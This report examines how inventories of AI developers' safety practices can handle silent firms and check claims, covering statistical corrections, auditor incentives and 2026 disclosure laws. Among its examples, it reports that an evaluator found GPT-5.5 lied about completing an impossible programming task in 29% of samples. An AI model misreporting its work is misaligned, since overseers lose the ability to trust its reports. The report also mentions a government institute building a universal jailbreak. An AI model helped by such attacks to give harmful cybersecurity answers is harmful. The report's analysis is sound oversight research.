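A majority vote would give the answer "yes", but it would be a poor method here. The product manager's answer and the system card may both be based on the same summary, which would make them one source.

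All three sources agree that outsiders tested some version before release, but they disagree about whether it was the version customers received. The system card could be literally true on either account, because it doesn't specify which version the experts tested.

The researchers should set their rules for confidence before they see any answers:

| Confidence | Rule |
|---|---|
| High | At least two independent first-hand sources agree, and no first-hand source disagrees |
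| Medium | There is one first-hand source, and no other source disagrees |
| Low | Anything else |

Under these rules, the entry has two parts:

- **Outside test of any version before release:** yes, medium confidence.
- **Outside test of the release version before release:** no, low confidence. The company's account differs.

A rough calculation shows why the second answer deserves low confidence. Suppose the researchers start with a 50% chance that outsiders tested the release version in time. They think Larkfield would publish its sentence 90% of the time if this were true and 50% of the time if it were false, so the system card multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8. They think the engineer would deny the test 10% of the time if it had happened, through a mistake or a grudge, and 70% of the time if it had not, so the denial divides the odds by seven. The product manager had only read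 the summary, so that interview doesn't change the odds.

Odds: 1 × 1.8 ÷ 7 = 0.26

Probability: 0.26 ÷ 1.26 = 20%

If the researchers wrongly treated the product manager's account as independent evidence, as informative as the system card, the probability would rise to 32%. If they thought the engineer would deny a real test 30% of the time instead of 10%, it would be 44% even without the product manager's account. "No" is the more likely answer, but this depends heavily on how far they trust the engineer.

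When the researchers count the agents that had an outside test of the release version, they should therefore treat Larkfield as unknown, just like a cell marked "None found". They should still publish the disagreement, because a reader who saw only "unknown" would not learn that the company's claim is in doubt.

If the security firm's staff confirm that they received the release version on 9 March, two independent first-hand sources will agree, and researchers can answer "no" with high confidence. If Larkfield produces a dated access record from February, the answer may change to "yes". Researchers should ask every company which version its testers received and when, so that the question doesn't reveal to Larkfield that one of its former engineers has talked.

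## Which statistical corrections work with a few dozen firms?

The most informative correction is to follow up with a random sample of silent firms until they answer, because no other correction collects new answers from them. Researchers can estimate roughly how many public documents they missed by comparing two independent searches. Weighting, selection models and comparisons of early and late replies usually need far more developers than the 10 to 70 in an AI inventory. Researchers can always report how much silent firms would have to differ from responding firms to overturn a conclusion.

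Suppose researchers ask 30 invented developers whether outsiders test their products before release, and every answer they get is true.

| Group | Firms | Replies | Replies reporting an outside test |
|---|---|---|---|
| US labs | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Enterprise vendors | 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Chinese firms | 5 | 0 | – |

Five of the seven firms that replied (71%) have had an outside test. The worst-case bounds for all 30 run from 17% to 93%.

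### Weighting the firms that reply

To weight the replies, researchers sort the firms into groups and divide the number of firms in each group by the number that replied. Each US lab's reply counts as 10 ÷ 5 = 2 firms, and each vendor's reply counts as 15 ÷ 2 = 7.5. For the US labs and vendors together, the weighted share with an outside test is:

(4 × 2 + 1 × 7.5) ÷ 25 = 62%

This estimate is right only if the firms that replied resemble those in the same group that didn't, so that answers are missing at random within groups. It also depends heavily on two vendors. The estimate would be 92% if both had reported a test and 32% if neither had.

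The Chinese firms' weight is undefined because none of the five responded, and 5 ÷ 0 has no value. The researchers could merge them with the vendors, but that would assume Chinese developers behave like American makers of workplace software. They could also leave the Chinese firms out, but the 62% would then describe 25 firms instead of 30. Adding the five back and allowing for every possible answer gives a range of 52% to 68%, before accounting for any error in the other two groups.

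*Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands*, a paper about clinical trials, distinguishes groups that happen to be empty from groups that are certain to be empty. A larger sample can fix only the first problem. If each of the five Chinese firms had a 20% chance of replying, all five would stay silent about a third of the time, so researchers couldn't tell from that silence which problem they had. Z.ai has returned safety surveys, which suggests that Chinese developers sometimes reply.

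Official statisticians would not weight data with so few responses. The US National Center for Education Statistics merged any group that had fewer than six cooperating schools or a weighting factor above three (*Development of Final School Nonresponse Cells for the 2014 Assessment*). All three groups of developers fail this test, and so would any merger of them. Even a single group of all 30 firms would have a factor of 4.3.

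The choice of groups matters as much as their size. Little and Vartivarian (2005) show in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?* that weighting reduces bias only if the groups differ in both response rate and outcome. They also warn that weighting can make bias worse.

The 2025 Transparency Index shows both effects because researchers also scored the six firms that wrote no report. The average for all 13 firms was 40.7, and the table shows estimates of that average based only on the seven firms that wrote a report.

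| How the firms are grouped | Estimated average for all 13 |
|---|---|
| No groups | 54.1 |
| Enterprise-focused or not | 45.6 |
| Open or closed model weights | 53.4 |
| Headquarters in the US or elsewhere | 56.4 |

Grouping firms by business focus removes nearly two-thirds of the error, but grouping them by headquarters increases it. AI21 Labs was the only firm outside the US to write a report, so its score of 66 is also used for Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, which averaged 25. Researchers with only the seven reports could have defended any of these groupings, but would not have known which was most accurate.

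Weighting is therefore a rough check for an inventory of this size, and researchers shouldn't publish a weighted figure as their main result. Even 67 systems may be too few. If companies replied about 11 of their 49 systems in the 2024 Agent Index, as the earlier calculation suggested, each reply would have to represent about 4.5 systems.

### Heckman's selection model

Weighting fails if firms that didn't reply differ in their safety practices from otherwise similar firms that did. James Heckman's *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error* (1979) offers a correction. Researchers commonly use it to study wages, which they can observe only for people with jobs.

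The model has two equations. One predicts whether a firm replies, and the other predicts its safety score. Each leaves something unexplained, and the two unexplained parts may be correlated, for example because a keen safety team improves a firm's practices and also answers its questionnaires. The average score of firms that reply is then:

Average score = predicted score + ρ × σ × λ

Here ρ is the correlation between the two unexplained parts, and σ is the standard deviation of the unexplained part of the score. λ measures how surprising a reply is. It is about 0.2 for a firm with a 90% chance of replying, 0.8 for one with a 50% chance and 1.6 for one with a 13% chance. A firm that replies despite a low chance of doing so probably has an unusual reason, so the model corrects its score more. Researchers calculate λ from the first equation and add it to the second as another predictor.

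To separate the effect of λ from everything else, researchers need a variable that affects whether a firm replies but doesn't affect its safety practices. Without one, the correction depends almost entirely on the assumption that the unexplained parts follow a bell curve, and seven replies are too few to check that.

The size of a firm's policy team is a doubtful candidate for a variable that affects whether the firm responds but not its safety practices. It may affect response, since one company told Wan and colleagues that its team was too busy to write a report. But a policy team may also write the safety framework and arrange outside tests, and a company that takes safety seriously may hire a larger team. Whether the researchers know somebody at the firm has a similar problem, because the people they know probably work on safety.

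Researchers could create a suitable variable by emailing every firm and also phoning a randomly chosen half, since the random choice can't affect a firm's safety practices. But suppose eight of the 15 firms they phoned replied, compared with three of the 15 they only emailed. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 13% of the time, so even a very successful phone campaign might not give the model a strong enough variable. The researchers would also have only 11 replies for the second equation, and the group of Chinese firms would still be a problem if none of them replied.

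Heckman's model is unsuitable for an inventory of 10 to 70 developers because its estimate would look precise but rest on assumptions that are harder to see than those behind a simple weight.

### Comparing early and late replies

Researchers often compare firms that replied at once with firms that needed a reminder, on the assumption that late respondents resemble nonrespondents. Armstrong and Overton (1977), in *Estimating Nonresponse Bias in Mail Surveys*, tested this assumption on published surveys with at least two reminders. They used the first two waves of replies to predict the third. For questions with a significant bias, the trend gave the correct direction 89% of the time. Where they had a prior reason to expect bias, projecting the trend cut the error by almost half.

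Their preferred method extends the trend to the last person who replied, and assumes that everyone still silent is like that person:

L = A₂ + (A₂ − A₁) × (X₂ − X₁) ÷ X₂

A₁ and A₂ are the shares answering yes in the first and second waves. X₁ and X₂ are the shares of the whole sample that had replied by the end of each wave. L is the predicted share for the nonrespondents.

In the invented inventory, suppose four firms reply to the first email and all have had an outside test. Three more reply after a reminder, and one of them has had a test. L is then about 5%, and the estimate for all 30 firms is 20%. If one "yes" had instead come after the reminder and one "no" before it, the seven answers would be the same, but L would be 63% and the estimate for all 30 firms would be 65%.

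Such swings are much smaller in the surveys that Armstrong and Overton used, where the first wave had a median of about 1,000 replies. A company may also reply late for reasons unrelated to its safety practices, such as a holiday or legal review. Replies sent after a reminder may be informative about firms that forgot to respond, but much less so about firms that refused.

The AI Safety Index gives reason to doubt that late respondents resemble nonrespondents, although its editions are separate surveys, not reminders for the same one. Anthropic and Google DeepMind ignored the July 2025 survey but answered the next, while DeepSeek ignored both. In 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the three leaders, and DeepSeek got an F.

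Researchers shouldn't use reply dates to adjust a result when they have fewer than about 20 replies. They should still record the date of every reply, since this takes almost no effort and a later team could pool the dates from several inventories.

### Pursuing a random group of silent firms

Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed a more direct solution in *The Problem of Non-Response in Sample Surveys* (1946). Researchers first send everyone a cheap questionnaire, then pick some of the nonrespondents at random and pursue them with a more expensive method, originally a personal interview. The answers from this group represent all the nonrespondents.

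The US Census Bureau has long followed up samples of nonrespondents. NORC, a survey research organisation, describes how the Bureau's American Community Survey does this with households that have not replied by post or telephone.

In the invented inventory, 23 firms are silent. Suppose the researchers pick eight at random, and all eight eventually answer. Two have had an outside test. The estimate for all 30 firms is:

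(5 + 23 × 2/8) ÷ 30 = 36%

The eight randomly drawn firms might be unrepresentative by chance, so a 95% range for all 30 firms runs from 23% to 60%, less than half as wide as the worst-case bounds of 17% to 93%. This range requires no assumption about why firms were silent, because a random draw gives firms that refused and firms that forgot the same chance of being picked.

Suppose instead that the researchers had followed up with all 23 and only the eight most willing had answered, again with two reporting a test. They would know nothing about the other 15, and the bounds would run from 23% to 73%. They would have no good reason to choose 36% or any other figure in that range as their estimate.

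Random selection also stops researchers from pursuing the easiest firms. Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel (2018), in *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs*, describe how survey staff can come to favour "quick wins", the reluctant cases they expect to resemble earlier respondents. For an AI inventory, these would probably be companies where the researchers have friends.

The method works well only if nearly all the chosen firms answer. If two of the eight refuse and two of the other six have had a test, the range widens to 23–77%. This is barely narrower than the 23–80% range from the same six answers given by volunteers. Researchers should therefore choose few enough firms to give each one a lot of attention.

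Follow-up can get a high response in some settings. In a 1942 study that Armstrong and Overton cite, Seerley Reid followed up with 9% of the people who had not returned a questionnaire, and 95% of that group answered. Companies with lawyers will be harder to persuade, but researchers can ask for much less. Anthropic and DeepSeek wouldn't write a 100-indicator transparency report, yet both responded when Wan and colleagues sent them draft scores. A firm that didn't complete a long form might answer one question about outside testing by phone.

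Business surveys usually pursue all of the largest firms but only a sample of the rest, because a few large firms account for most of an industry's sales. That reason doesn't apply to an AI inventory that reports a percentage of firms, since each firm counts equally. But readers want to know what OpenAI and Google do, so a team could pursue every leading developer and a random sample of the others. It would then count the leading developers separately and apply the sample's result only to the firms it was drawn from.

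A silent firm outside the random group may reply late. Its answer should go in the published entry, but strictly it should not change the estimate, because the random group already represents that firm. Thompson and colleagues say that survey managers find this rule extremely distasteful, so in practice managers count the late replies and accept a small bias. Managers limit this bias by choosing the random group late in the survey, when few other replies are still expected.

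The Agent Index team could try following up with silent developers now, since it already knows which ones they are and its online correction form is still open. But firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba may never answer anyone, and follow-up can't help with a group made up only of such firms.

### Filling gaps from similar firms or earlier answers

Imputation replaces a missing answer with an estimate. In a chapter of the National Academies' *Studies of Welfare Populations* (2002), Mohadjer and Choudhry describe it as the usual treatment for skipped questions (item nonresponse), and weighting as the standard one for surveys not answered at all (unit nonresponse). They caution that no such method can be expected to eliminate the effects of missing data.

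One version fills in a firm's missing answers by copying those of a similar firm, which can work surprisingly well. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic satisfied every transparency indicator that OpenAI did except two, on bug bounties and data retention. Anthropic scored 46 and OpenAI 35, so copying OpenAI's results into Anthropic's row would have filled 85 of the 100 cells correctly. But 13 of the 15 errors would have marked Anthropic as failing an indicator it satisfied, leaving its total 11 points too low.

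That pair makes the method look better than it is, because Wan and colleagues singled it out for being so alike. xAI also makes a leading chatbot, but using OpenAI's score as an estimate of xAI's would have given a figure 21 points too high. Before seeing the scores, researchers would have had little reason to think OpenAI was a better match for Anthropic than for xAI.

The other version carries forward the firm's own earlier answer. Anthropic and Mistral were the two firms that stopped writing transparency reports after 2024. This method would have overstated Anthropic's 2025 score by five points and Mistral's by 37, although some of the difference comes from the new indicators.

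Single facts can go out of date just as quickly. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024, but none of them in 2025. Imputing a "yes" for 2025 would have hidden the kind of change that an annual index is meant to detect.

Imputation works worst when a firm doesn't respond because its practices have changed. xAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had a whistleblowing policy, then did not return the 2026 survey. If xAI had dropped the policy, that might be why it didn't respond, and carrying its 2025 answer forward would credit it with a policy it no longer had.

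Imputing an answer is reasonable for a stable fact, such as the location of a company's headquarters. For a safety practice, the inventory should print the old answer with its date and mark the current answer as unknown. Researchers can still use imputed values to test how much a total might change, as long as readers can't mistake them for evidence.

### Estimating what two searches both missed

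Researchers also miss documents that companies have published. If two people search independently, the overlap between their findings shows how thorough each search was. Ecologists use the same idea, called capture-recapture, to count wild animals. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and count how many of the marked ones appear in a second catch.

Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique*, applied it to medical literature. They looked for randomised trials in one journal, *Diabetic Medicine*, by searching a database and separately by reading through the issues. The formula is:

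N = M × n ÷ m

The first search found M items, the second found n, and m items appeared in both. N is the estimated total. Spoor and colleagues estimated that the journal had published 160 trials and that both searches had missed two of them, with a 95% range of zero to six.

The Transparency Index team came close to running such an experiment when people and an AI agent searched separately for information on the same six firms. The people missed information on an average of 13 indicators per firm, and the agent on eight. Suppose both found information on another 40. The people then found 48 and the agent found 53:

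N = 48 × 53 ÷ 40 = 63.6

The two searches together found 61 pieces of information, of which 40 were found by both, 8 only by the people, and 13 only by the other search. The estimated number that both missed is 8 × 13 ÷ 40, or about 2.6. By this estimate, the people alone found about 75% of the available information, and the two searches together found 96%. Spoor and colleagues' version of the formula for small numbers gives an estimate of 2.5 missed, with a 95% range of zero to about six.

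The figure of 2.6 is only an illustration, because Wan and colleagues don't report how many indicators both searches covered. Forty may be too many, since the six firms averaged only 25 points. A document can be relevant without earning a point, but 61 indicators with information still looks high for such secretive companies. The annotators also recorded which search had found more, so both searches may have found something for an indicator counted as "missed".

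The estimate is probably also too low because the two searches tend to find the same items. The formula works only if finding an item in one search makes it no more likely to turn up in the other. Both searches covered the companies' own websites and related pages, where a prominent model card would be easy for both to find and a statement buried in an old help page would be hard for both. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) shows how to allow for this. The number of items missed by both searches is the shortcut figure multiplied by an odds ratio, which is 1 if the searches are independent and higher if they tend to find the same things.

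| Indicators found by both | Missed by both, odds ratio 1 | Odds ratio 3 | Odds ratio 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.2 | 15.6 | 26.0 |
| 40 | 2.6 | 7.8 | 13.0 |

The data from two searches can't reveal the odds ratio, so researchers have to choose a plausible range for it.

However, the people and the agent had different strengths, which reduces the overlap between their searches and makes the pooled estimate too high. The people did better on the resources used to build a model, which usually meant reading a few long documents closely. The agent did better on how companies distribute and monitor their models, where the information is scattered over many pages. Researchers can reduce this overestimate by applying the formula to each subject separately, since the searches then need to be independent only within a subject. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size*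 (2021) develops this approach. If the 40 shared indicators were spread evenly over the three subjects, the total would still be about 2.6, so the different strengths may matter little here.

Capture-recapture suits a small inventory better than the other formulas because it counts documents or cells, and even 30 firms have hundreds of those. It can't detect a practice that a company has never disclosed. It also requires two separate searches. Staufer and colleagues ran their language model only on finished entries, so its results can't serve as the second search. Next time they could have the model fill in the eight safety columns before it sees the researchers' answers, and have a person check its findings, since the Transparency Index's agent returned some irrelevant material.

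### How different would the silent firms have to be?

Every correction described so far depends on an assumption about missing information. Sensitivity analysis shows how the result changes as that assumption changes. It should be the default for an inventory because it works with any number of firms and needs no new data.

Among firms that replied in the invented inventory, the odds of having had an outside test are five to two, or 2.5. Researchers can divide these odds by a number, δ, to get the odds for the silent firms. A δ of 1 means both groups have the same odds, and a δ of 3 means the odds are three times as high among firms that replied.

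| δ | Silent firms with an outside test | All 30 firms with an outside test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 71% |
| 2 | 56% | 59% |
| 3 | 45% | 52% |
| 4 | 38% | 46% |
| 10 | 20% | 32% |

The researchers can conclude that most of the 30 developers have had an outside test only if δ is below 3.25. At 3.25, only 10 of the 23 silent firms have had one, which brings the total to 15 of the 30, exactly half.

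Researchers can judge whether a δ of 3.25 is large by looking at an inventory where the silent firms' results are known. In the 2025 Transparency Index, four of the seven firms that wrote reports named the outside parties they pay to evaluate risks, compared with one of the six that did not. The odds are 1.33 and 0.2, so δ is 6.7. For openly released model weights, δ was only 1.5. These figures are a rough guide because they come from 13 firms and measure disclosure. But the δ for naming outside evaluators, the measure closest to outside testing, is about twice the 3.25 needed to overturn the conclusion, so the researchers should not say that most developers have had an outside test.

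They could safely say that at least a quarter of the firms have had a test. This would be false only if no more than two of the 23 silent firms had one, and δ would have to be about 26.

Researchers who are confident only about the direction of the bias can still narrow the range of possible answers. In an example from Armstrong and Overton, 80% of people respond to a survey, and 1% of them plan to buy a new product. The true figure could be anywhere from 0.8% to 20.8%, but if nonrespondents are less interested than respondents, it is between 0.8% and 1%. Similarly, if developers that didn't respond are no more likely than the others to have had an outside test, the bounds for the 30 firms shrink from 17–93% to 17–71%. Armstrong and Overton's expert judges were fairly good at guessing the direction. On questions with a real bias, they were right 66% of the time on average and picked the wrong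 direction 9% of the time.

Applied to real companies, the same approach shows that the 23 firms on the Transparency Index team's list very likely average below 50 out of 100. For the whole list to average 50, the ten firms without scores would have to average 62.

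## How can a firm's answers be checked, and does a legal duty to report help?

Researchers can check a firm's answer against its documents, its earlier answers, outside evidence and, if they get inside access, its internal records. A legal duty to report makes it harder for a firm to stay silent. But as of December 2026, the main disclosure laws cover only a few of the developers in the AI Agent Index, and they don't guarantee that a report is true.

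### Five checks, from cheapest to strongest

A validation check compares a reported answer with evidence the respondent did not control. The first two checks in the table barely meet this definition because they mostly use the firm's own documents, but they take little enough work that every inventory could use them.

| Check | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a document behind each claim | Claims with nothing behind them | Documents that are wrong or flattering |
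| Compare the firm's documents and answers over time | Contradictions, omissions and practices the firm has dropped | A false claim that the firm repeats everywhere |
| Compare claims with incidents and outside tests | Safeguards that failed in public or under test | Failures that nobody has noticed |
| Re-check a random sample of entries | Researchers' mistakes, and false claims if the re-check uses new evidence | Errors that both checks share |
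| Inspect internal records | Tests that never happened or that covered the wrong version | Events that the firm hid or never recorded |

A firm's answers are easier to check when they cite documents, as the 2026 survey for the AI Safety Index shows. The Future of Life Institute asked companies how they had prepared for an AI emergency. Z.ai ticked all five measures, including a live drill in the past year and the ability to restore an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours, but its published answer cites no document. OpenAI described withdrawing an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering, and linked to an account of what happened. Z.ai may be as well prepared, but only OpenAI gave researchers something to check. Because the public could see GPT-4o's behaviour change, researchers can also confirm the withdrawal without relying on OpenAI.

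Re-checking a random sample of entries lets researchers estimate how many errors remain in the rest. The 2025 Agent Index has 105 non-blank safety cells. Suppose a second team re-checks a random 21 of them using fresh evidence. If ten of the 105 are wrong, the team has a 90% chance of finding at least one error. If all 21 are right, the team can be 95% confident that no more than 12 of the 105 are wrong. Neither conclusion holds if the team picks easy cells instead of a random sample.

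A second document from the same firm adds much less evidence than an independent source. If the policy team copied its statement from the system card, the two count as one source, as do the system card and the product manager at the invented company Larkfield.

### Tracing one answer about GPT-5.5

The institute's survey asked companies whether they had commissioned independent organisations to test their most capable public model for dangerous capabilities before release. It defined "independent" as having no financial or governance ties to the company. The survey form listed OpenAI's model as GPT-5, but OpenAI answered for GPT-5.5, so a researcher checking its answer needs the GPT-5.5 system card.

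OpenAI answered yes and named eight organisations. One of them, the evaluation group METR, had early access but chose not to evaluate the model directly, so counting the names would overstate how many organisations did. The other seven were two government bodies (the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute), SecureBio, Irregular, Apollo Research, Gray Swan and FAR.AI.

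OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has sections on tests by the first five. It also describes outside attempts to break the model's safeguards but doesn't name the groups behind them, so the survey adds Gray Swan and FAR.AI.

The two documents describe the tested versions differently. In the survey, OpenAI says testers received early versions and the final launch candidates. The system card says SecureBio tested two pre-release versions from 2 to 9 April, which differed slightly from the model OpenAI released later that month. It says the government institutes and Apollo had "representative" versions. Both accounts could be true, since a company can still adjust a launch candidate before release. The survey asked whether each company had released the version it tested, but the answer printed for OpenAI appears to belong to Google DeepMind.

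The system card also contains bad news that the survey answer leaves out. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that giving the UK institute inside information about its safeguards had allowed more rigorous testing. According to the card, the UK institute's experts then took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a method that got harmful answers to every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the UK institute from verifying that the final version worked.

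The survey question didn't ask for results, so OpenAI's answer wasn't false. Still, a reader who saw only the survey would think the safeguards had passed a demanding test, when the last result the UK institute could confirm was that it had broken an earlier version.

OpenAI's next survey answer weakens its claim that the testers were independent. The answer lists only the two government institutes and METR as having no financial ties to the company. Irregular, Apollo and SecureBio are on its list of testers without governance ties, while Gray Swan and FAR.AI are on neither list. By the survey's definition, only two of the seven organisations that tested the model clearly count as independent. A strict reader might also object that companies don't commission government institutes, which would put even OpenAI's "yes" in doubt.

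OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties in California and the EU, and published it on 28 May, five weeks after the system card (OpenAI, 2026). In it, OpenAI says it "may" seek input from outside experts, including independent evaluators. That doesn't confirm any outside test of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI could skip outside testing next time without contradicting this statement.

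A legal filing would be better evidence, because a false one could lead to a penalty. California requires large developers releasing a model to describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. OpenAI can meet this duty in its own published report, so the filing would come from the same source as the system card. OpenAI also prepares a safety report on each covered model under the EU's rules, but the full report isn't public.

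The best outside evidence comes from the UK institute. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* confirms that the institute tested the model. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports an average pass rate of 71.4% on expert tasks. The system card gives 66.7%, although both sources give 52.4% for the previous model, GPT-5.4. The institute may have repeated the test or used a different version. The gap is well within the card's margin of error of 15.9 points, so it doesn't cast doubt on whether the test took place.

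Even this evidence is not fully independent of OpenAI. Testers need the company's approval to publish results from before a release, and OpenAI has the final say over what goes into its system cards. The researchers could record the answer in four parts, using the confidence rules from the Larkfield example:

| Part of the claim | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outsiders tested GPT-5.5 | Yes, high confidence: OpenAI and the UK institute both report it |
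| They did so before release | Yes, medium confidence: mainly OpenAI's account |
| They had no financial ties to OpenAI | Yes for two of the seven, unconfirmed for five |
| They confirmed that the final cyber safeguards worked | Unconfirmed: OpenAI says they blocked other testers' attacks, but the UK institute could not verify them |

The trace uses a handful of documents and would take a researcher perhaps half a day. Tracing every safety cell in an inventory would take far more time, which is another reason to choose a random sample.

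### Checking 16 companies' promises to the White House

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) checked whether sixteen companies had kept commitments they made in 2023 and 2024, such as testing models before release and protecting unreleased model weights. The researchers turned eight commitments into a detailed scoring rubric, then searched public documents for evidence that each company had met them.

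OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, and the average was 53%. The average for the security of model weights was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The other five must have averaged about 54%, so some companies found something they could safely publish on the subject.

Scoring missing evidence as zero is a fair test of accountability but, as with other blanks, a zero doesn't mean that the company leaves its weights unprotected. A company has good reason to withhold details that would help a thief, but it could still publish who audited its security, when, and against which standard. OpenAI, for example, says in its governance framework that it encrypts its weights, requires several people to approve access, and uses outside assessments to test its controls. This disclosure is useful, but only someone with inside access could confirm that the controls work.

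### When firms choose and pay their auditors

Inside access helps only if the inspector reports honestly. The best evidence on how to get honest reports comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire private auditors. The auditors visited three times a year, measured emissions, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

Some auditors were probably inventing at least part of their data, despite strict formal rules. A plant could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, which was often less than the cost of taking the measurements. Under the rules, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

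Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to these private audits, and randomly put half of them under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could no longer choose one.
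2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. These are called back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The other plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the study, the researchers ordered back-checks at a random sample of these plants too, so they could compare reported pollution with independent measurements under both systems.

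Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring more honest people.

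The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in readings, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so these plants had the most to fear from an honest report.

The researchers introduced all four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Some of the improvement may have come from the higher pay or the back-checks, and assigning auditors at random might do much less without them.

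AI developers' arrangements with evaluators resemble Gujarat's old system more than its new one. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it pays outside evaluators and never makes payment depend on their conclusions. That rule is sensible, but an evaluator who disappoints a client may still not get the next contract, which is the incentive that worried Duflo and colleagues. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so losing one as a client could badly damage an evaluator's business.

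There is no comparable evidence that AI evaluators falsify results, and some of their published findings are unflattering to developers. Apollo found that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4, and OpenAI included this in its system card. But readers can't tell how many unflattering findings never appeared in a system card.

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to retain an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the state's new safety law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, auditors must get all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. This is much better access than any inventory team has. But the developer still hires the auditor, and Gujarat's rules on auditor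 competence and rotation did little to offset the same conflict of interest.

A draft federal bill would have the government license auditing organisations, but developers would still hire them, according to DLA Piper (2026). Although licensing can exclude incompetent auditors, it doesn't stop a developer from choosing the most lenient of the competent ones.

Illinois could fix this fairly easily, because its law already lets a state agency charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering it. A similar fee could pay for the audits. The agency would assign auditors at random and send a second team to repeat a random fifth of the tests on the same saved version of the model. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, because few organisations can test advanced models and many of them have worked for the developers. A safety audit also involves more judgement than a pollution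 reading, so two honest auditors would disagree more often.

### What disclosure laws require in December 2026

Four laws matter most for these inventories. The state laws set a threshold based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and their main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| Law | In force | Models covered | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty |
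|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Over 10²⁶ operations | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Over 10²⁶ operations | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From January 2027, with main duties from 2028 | Over 10²⁶ operations | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
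| EU AI Act, rules for models with systemic risk | Since August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Generally over 10²⁵ operations, whatever the firm's revenue | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model. The framework must explain how the developer identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. The developer must also summarize for the state the risks from using its models internally. Smaller developers that train frontier models have lighter duties.

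New York's law began as a stricter bill. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that, after later amendments, it follows much the same template as the laws in California and Illinois. The legislature originally included an audit requirement, but negotiators removed it after months of heavy influence from industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

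The EU requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for openly released models. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

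The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to write a safety framework and send a report on each covered model to the European Commission's AI Office. They must generally use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Meta refused to sign the code, but it still has to obey the Act.

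Much of the information stays confidential. In California, developers can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if they describe and justify the redactions. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the state will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. In the EU, signatories send full reports to the AI Office but publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce risk. An inventory team may therefore learn that a developer has a reporting process but not what it reported.

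Outsiders can't easily see enforcement either. In February 2026, the watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said its safety report had clarified ambiguous wording in the framework. Fortune (2026) reports that California's Department of Justice would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. The accusation was possible only because OpenAI had published its framework and its safety report, which counts in the law's favour. But an inventory team still can't record whether OpenAI complied.

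### Most developers in the Agent Index fall outside

The state laws' main duties clearly apply to only three of the 22 developers in the 2025 Agent Index. Few companies publish how much computing power they use for training, so the table is an estimate.

| Status under California's main duties | Developers | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly covered: OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | 3 | 10 |
| Possibly covered: Alibaba, ByteDance and Microsoft | 3 | At least 3 |
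| Probably outside | 16 | Up to 17 |

Between 16 and 19 of the 22 developers (73% to 86%) fall outside the legal duty to report. HubSpot has enough revenue to be covered, but it builds Breeze on other companies' models instead of training a frontier model itself. Most makers of workplace agents also build on other companies' models, and this group has the most blank safety cells.

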